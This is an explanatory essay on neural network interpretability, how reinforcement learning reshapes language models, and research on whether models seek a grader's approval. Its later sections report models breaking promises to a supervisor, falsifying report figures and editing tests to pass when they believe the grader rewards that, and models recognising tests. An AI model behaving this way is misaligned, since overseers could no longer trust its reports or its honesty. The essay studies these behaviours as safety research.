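Cammarata takes the opposite view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. The essay discusses neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers attributed these mixtures to superposition and used sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

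Cammarata argues that most of these mixtures arise through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first detects one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected two unrelated patterns.

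Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata made architectural changes that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn, while keeping the model's size and training data the same. With these changes, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

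Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and notes that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the loss by just 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with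 95% accuracy.

The result about sparse activity looks different across models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family of ordinary, single-group models.

| Family | Model size (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
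| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons in total, but a smaller share of the neurons they have (in Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%). Even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining a single prediction can involve hundreds of thousands of them. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main function.

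Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" in two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

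These results weaken the case for entanglement in language models, but they don't rule out fracture. Suppose a model has one neuron that helps add pencils and another that helps add chickens. Each has a single, easily described job, so both are clean in Cammarata's sense, but the model has still learned addition twice. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of these represented concepts related to the fact, so they were readable, but the fact did not depend on any one of them. To test for fracture, researchers could find the neurons a model uses for addition in one setting, switch them off, and check whether addition fails equally in other settings.

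Readable neurons also don't guarantee that the hidden state as a whole behaves simply. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added to its hidden states at four different strengths. If each direction stood for one concept, adding the vector at a higher strength should have produced more of the same concept. Hewitt deliberately searched for this vector, so ordinary text may never produce such hidden states. Still, the result shows that a direction's effect at one strength may not predict its effect at another.

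### Whether organisation improves during pretraining

Studies of finished models can't show whether training made them better organised. Crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several checkpoints at once, can follow individual features through training. *Crosscoding Through Time* applies them to Pythia after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Early features often detect particular tokens, such as the fragment "-ans" in "vans". Later ones respond to whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continues after accuracy on the test task has levelled off, so a model's features can change while its scores stay the same. Ge and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders to follow concepts across checkpoints.

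One feature for a whole group of words can replace many narrow detectors, which is the kind of reuse Kumar and colleagues hope for. But crosscoders show what a model represents, not how it computes it, so two separate mechanisms could still be producing the same feature in different contexts.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts, including parts of speech and types of named entity, through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. At each checkpoint they trained linear classifiers to read the concepts from the hidden states. To correct for classifiers memorising individual words, they subtracted the score of a classifier trained on random labels for the same words. By this measure, the concepts usually became steadily easier to read throughout training.

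Wang and colleagues also measured how sensitive the next-token loss was to each concept's directions. If a concept occupies 16 of a hidden state's 2,048 directions, 16 random directions would receive 1/128 of the squared gradient on average. If the concept's directions receive 1/16, which is eight times as much, the score is log₂ 8 = 3. They then subtracted the score of the random-label control and called the result Concept Energy.

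Concept Energy first peaked before the concept was becoming easier to read at the fastest rate for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For the grammatical and semantic concepts, it mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. Billa found that effective rank in Pythia was lowest between steps 32 and 256, so the period of greatest sensitivity overlaps with both the low point in rank and the start of its recovery. The concepts then generally became easier to read while representations were spreading out again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better-organised representations always use fewer directions.

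## How a claim about representations differs from a claim about optimising for outputs

The measurements so far describe how networks encode their inputs, but they don't show what a trained model pursues, if anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

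Training optimised the reward for coins. The network must have formed some representation of the level, but the reward did not directly depend on that representation. The agent's behaviour was directed at getting to the right-hand side of the level, which researchers could tell only by moving the coin and watching where the agent went. Inspecting its hidden states for walls, gaps and coins would not have been enough, since an agent that sought coins would need to represent the same things. In this sense, a model pursues an outcome if its behaviour adjusts to keep producing that outcome when circumstances change.

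### Output entropy

Here are two next-token distributions, each with its output entropy:

| Text so far | Probabilities | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "The fair coin landed on" | heads 0.5, tails 0.5 | 1 bit |
| "The capital of France is" | Paris 0.98, two other tokens 0.01 each | 0.16 bits |

Both could come from an excellent model. Nothing in the first text shows how the coin landed, so the best prediction is an even split. A model that gave "heads" a probability of 0.9 would lower its output entropy to 0.47 bits, but its average loss would rise from 1 bit to 1.74 bits, because its loss would be high whenever the coin landed on tails.

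The average next-token loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's prediction. Training can reduce only the KL divergence. A model that predicts coin tosses well must therefore have high output entropy on them, however compact its hidden states are.

More compact representations can produce less confident outputs. A model could give hundreds of differently worded prompts about fair coins nearly the same hidden state, with the small remaining variation along a single line. The effective rank would be 1, but the output entropy would be 1 bit for every prompt. Four groups of prompts with the certain answers "Paris", "Rome", "Cairo" and "Lima" need four distinct hidden states. If these states are equally common and equally far apart, their effective rank is 3, while the output entropy is close to zero.

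Output entropy can also change while the hidden states stay the same. Most systems divide the token scores by a setting called the temperature before they pick a token. At a temperature of 1, two tokens with scores of 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy is 0.84 bits. At a temperature of 0.25, the scores become 4 and 0, and the entropy falls to 0.13 bits.

### Effective rank after pretraining

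Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, which AI2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference training with DPO. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR).

For DPO, they suggest that the rise comes from the form of the loss. For a preferred response and a rejected one, the loss is

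−ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function and r is a constant β times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since the start of DPO. The loss falls as the two responses move apart. This has the same form as contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching examples from non-matching ones, and image models trained that way also tend to use more directions as they learn.

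For supervised fine-tuning, they suggest that the model spreads out its representations to memorise particular instructions and responses. To see whether this has a downside, they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on the Anthropic-HH conversations and tested them on another set. Checkpoints with more pretraining did better on new examples from Anthropic-HH, but their loss on the other set did not improve in the same way. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint on the other set and had a language model compare the two versions' answers. The Anthropic-HH version won 14% of comparisons for early checkpoints and 9% for late ones.

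The late checkpoints had a higher effective rank, so Li and colleagues connect high rank with sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data. But those checkpoints had also seen far more text, and the experiment can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of more text. The Tülu result has a similar weakness because it covers one model whose developers ran the stages in a fixed order. The fall during RLVR might depend partly on the expansion that came before it.

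### Success in k attempts

If the fall in rank made the model's answers less varied, it should show when the model has many tries at a problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Estimating it from a single batch of k answers would be noisy, so researchers sample a larger number N, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

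C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs leave it out, so pass@2 is 0.5. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Li and colleagues used N = 512.

With 16 attempts at AMC-23, a set of problems from American mathematics competitions, the model did better after 2,400 steps of RLVR than it had after only fine-tuning and DPO. With 256 attempts, it did worse after those 2,400 steps than it had before RLVR or at intermediate RLVR checkpoints.

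A made-up benchmark of two problems shows how this can happen. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier problem in 5% of attempts and the harder one in 0.5%. Afterwards, it solves the easier one in 50% of attempts and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Li and colleagues interpret their result to mean that training made the model much more useful to anyone who asks once, but removed a rare way of reaching the harder answer. They cite earlier work by Yue and colleagues (2025), which suggested that RLVR mostly amplifies what the starting model could already do.

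Lucky guesses may explain part of the reversal, because a checker that tests only the final answer accepts them, and they help a more varied model when k is large. The reversal also isn't inevitable. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reports that much longer reinforcement learning, with measures to stop output entropy from collapsing, produced a model that beat its starting model on some tasks even with many attempts.

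### Whether the two declines share a cause

Reinforcement learning tends to lower output entropy because it scores answers differently from the next-token loss. Suppose one method of solving a problem works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time, and people use them equally often. The next-token loss is lowest when the model also uses them equally often, which succeeds 55% of the time, but the expected reward is highest when the model always uses the first method. The reward doesn't favour keeping the second method unless developers add a term that keeps the model varied or close to its starting point.

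Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that output entropy dropped sharply early in such training, in models from several families. Performance R followed the output entropy H closely, along the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. If the relation holds, performance can't exceed b − a, the value at which the entropy runs out.

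They also explained what causes the drop. To a first approximation, the change in output entropy after a small update is the negative of the covariance between the possible tokens' log-probabilities and the changes in their scores. Entropy therefore falls when the update raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. With two tokens at 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Raising the likelier token's score by 0.5 lowers the entropy to 0.56 bits, while raising the other token's score by 0.5 instead increases it to 0.87 bits. A model that is often right is mostly rewarded for what it already tends to produce, so the updates that lower entropy dominate.

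So output entropy and effective rank both fall during this kind of training. This may be because the rewards repeatedly strengthen a few patterns of computation. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the strongest direction of the change in each weight matrix alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. If a few directions account for most of what the model learns, its hidden states might come to vary mainly along them.

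But narrow changes to the weights can lower or raise effective rank, depending on where they lie relative to the existing variance. If hidden states have variances of 4 and 1 along two directions, their effective rank is 1.65. Adding a variance of 3 to the stronger direction lowers it to 1.46, but adding the same amount to the weaker direction raises it to 2.

Output entropy and effective rank may also move in opposite directions during supervised fine-tuning. Effective rank rose during this stage in Tülu 3.1, while output entropy may have fallen, because fine-tuning usually shows the model one response per prompt and so favours concentrating probability on that response. Li and colleagues reported pass@k, which reflects the variety of answers only indirectly. A more direct test would repeat RLVR while holding output entropy at its starting level. If effective rank still fell, the loss of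 variety in the outputs could not be the cause.

### Testing what a model pursues

Neither decline shows what a trained model pursues. Højmark and colleagues tested directly for one possible goal, the approval of the grader, which is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that pursues the grader's approval will behave like one that does what its developers intend as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so a test has to use cases where the two goals conflict.

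The simplest way would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models may not believe it or may recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. They generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style. They generated about as many in which another authority prefers the opposite style. The other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

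An earlier design failed because it described only one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. The later design describes two authorities with opposing preferences, so the model can't satisfy both.

They then trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the grader's preferred style at rate R₁, and the second uses that same style, now disfavoured by its grader, at rate R₂, the measure is

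gap = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. Log odds keep the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to satisfy a different authority. The test usually identified the right authority. In the version trained to satisfy the grader, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the rate of one style by 81 percentage points on short Python tasks. But the version trained to satisfy users slightly favoured the grader's preferences on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader's preferences.

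### Reward-seeking during reinforcement learning

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a version without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, so the late model hadn't simply become more responsive to all kinds of documents.

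Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty. In the other, they said the reverse. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
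|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents. It nearly stopped breaking promises when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty thus depended heavily on what it took the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, showed a similar pattern.

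Models that had learned to reward-hack, or cheat on tests to get a high score, shifted more toward the grader's preferred style. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version that cheated.

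Højmark and colleagues list several weaknesses. Their evidence for a rise comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways, and models sometimes failed to apply a belief they could recite when asked. The test also doesn't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

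vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable answers produces reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup.

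### Which traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why a trait such as reward-seeking becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. It uses a framework called trait selection decomposition to express the pressures on a trait as measurable quantities. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

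In a simplified calculation, training consists of 1,000 rewarded updates, each of which makes the strategies that would have earned the reward 1% more likely relative to the rest. A general strategy of working out what the grader wants starts 1,000 times less likely than a habit suited to one kind of task. With a single kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the habit stays 1,000 times more likely. With ten kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit is reinforced by only 100 updates and grows by a factor of 2.7. The general strategy is reinforced by all 1,000 and grows by a factor of about 21,000, so it ends up nearly eight times as likely as any habit.

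The post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at first, and the variety needed follows roughly a power law in its initial rarity.

Both arguments assume that a rare strategy gets enough chances to earn rewards. In practice, a model can be rewarded only for strategies it tries, so training may reinforce already common strategies the most. The research group Geodesic examines this rich-get-richer effect in another toy model, focusing on how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result. If the effect is strong, two models with similar representations but different initial strategies could end up pursuing different things.

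Reward is also only one of several aims that would earn high scores in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A test that contrasts the grader with users or developers can't tell all of these motivations apart.

### Coherence in behaviour

Researchers have also asked whether a model's choices fit together well enough to count as pursuing anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model in which every outcome has a utility, a number for how much it is preferred, with some random variation. The probability of choosing x over y is

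Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

Consistent preferences don't go in circles, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices among three outcomes would produce a circle a quarter of the time. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, circles appeared less than 1% of the time. The utility model generally fitted the preferences of more capable models better. As models became more capable, their utilities also became more alike, which the researchers call utility convergence.

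These are answers to short questions, and a model may not act on the ranking they imply. The questions also forced a choice, so some answers may reflect weak tendencies more than firm preferences. A model that has learned how people usually rank outcomes could also give consistent answers by reproducing that ranking.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead. They divided a model's error over repeated attempts into bias, the part that stays the same, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence is the share of the error due to variance. If the correct answer is 10, a model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has a squared error of 9, but its outputs average 10, so the error is all variance and its incoherence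 is 1.

Across tests of knowledge, coding and safety, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often just as incoherent, or more so. The researchers infer that when capable AI fails at hard tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

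Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 3, total error falls from 18 to 4 but incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An erratic model may also be optimising for a stable objective but failing at difficult steps. Variance between attempts depends partly on output entropy, so lowering the temperature could make the same model look more coherent without changing what it optimises for.

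The two results can both be true because one concerns short choices and the other long tasks. Neither study measured effective rank or similarity between hidden states, so they provide no direct evidence on whether orderly representations lead to coherent behaviour.

### From shared representations to shared aims

There is a reasonable case that if models converge on the same representations, they will also converge on the same aims. A model can pursue only what it can represent in some form, so shared concepts narrow the range of likely aims. If human values are among the concepts that any capable model of human life must learn, developers would only have to direct a model toward something it already represents. Some of the same pressures may also shape both representations and aims. Huh and colleagues argued that learning many tasks forces models toward a common representation, and the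 work on reinforcement learning suggests that many tasks favour strategies that work for all of them. Utility convergence is the most direct evidence, because it is found by comparing models' preferences.

Showing that a model represents something does not show that the model acts for its sake. Suppose two models have identical hidden states, which contain one number for the style the grader prefers and another for the style the user prefers. The first model's output weights use the grader's number, and the second model's use the user's. CKA and mKNN between the hidden states are both 1. The models produce the same code when the grader and user prefer the same style, but different code when they don't.

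Højmark and colleagues' validation experiment comes close to a real case. Their three versions of gpt-oss-120b started from the same weights and received only small additions to them, so they probably kept very similar representations, although the researchers didn't measure this. One version followed the grader, another followed the leadership, and the third followed users, but less reliably.

A model can also represent the grader without seeking its approval, since an honest model may need to know how its work will be scored. To show that such a representation matters, researchers must change it and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic pushed Claude Fable 5's hidden states away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This is evidence about how one model uses one representation,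 which similarity scores between models can't provide.

Models with the same kind of aim may still favour different outcomes. Two reward-seeking models would behave quite differently if one model's grader rewarded honesty and the other's rewarded finished tasks. Measuring utility convergence avoids this problem because it compares preferences over the same outcomes, but shared training text and similar post-training could explain that convergence without shared representations.

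Researchers could test the inference within one training run by comparing the hidden states of early and late reinforcement learning checkpoints on the same inputs, and applying the contrastive test to each checkpoint. If each input kept nearly the same near neighbours while the gap in favour of the grader grew as it did in o3, that would show that similar representations are compatible with different aims.
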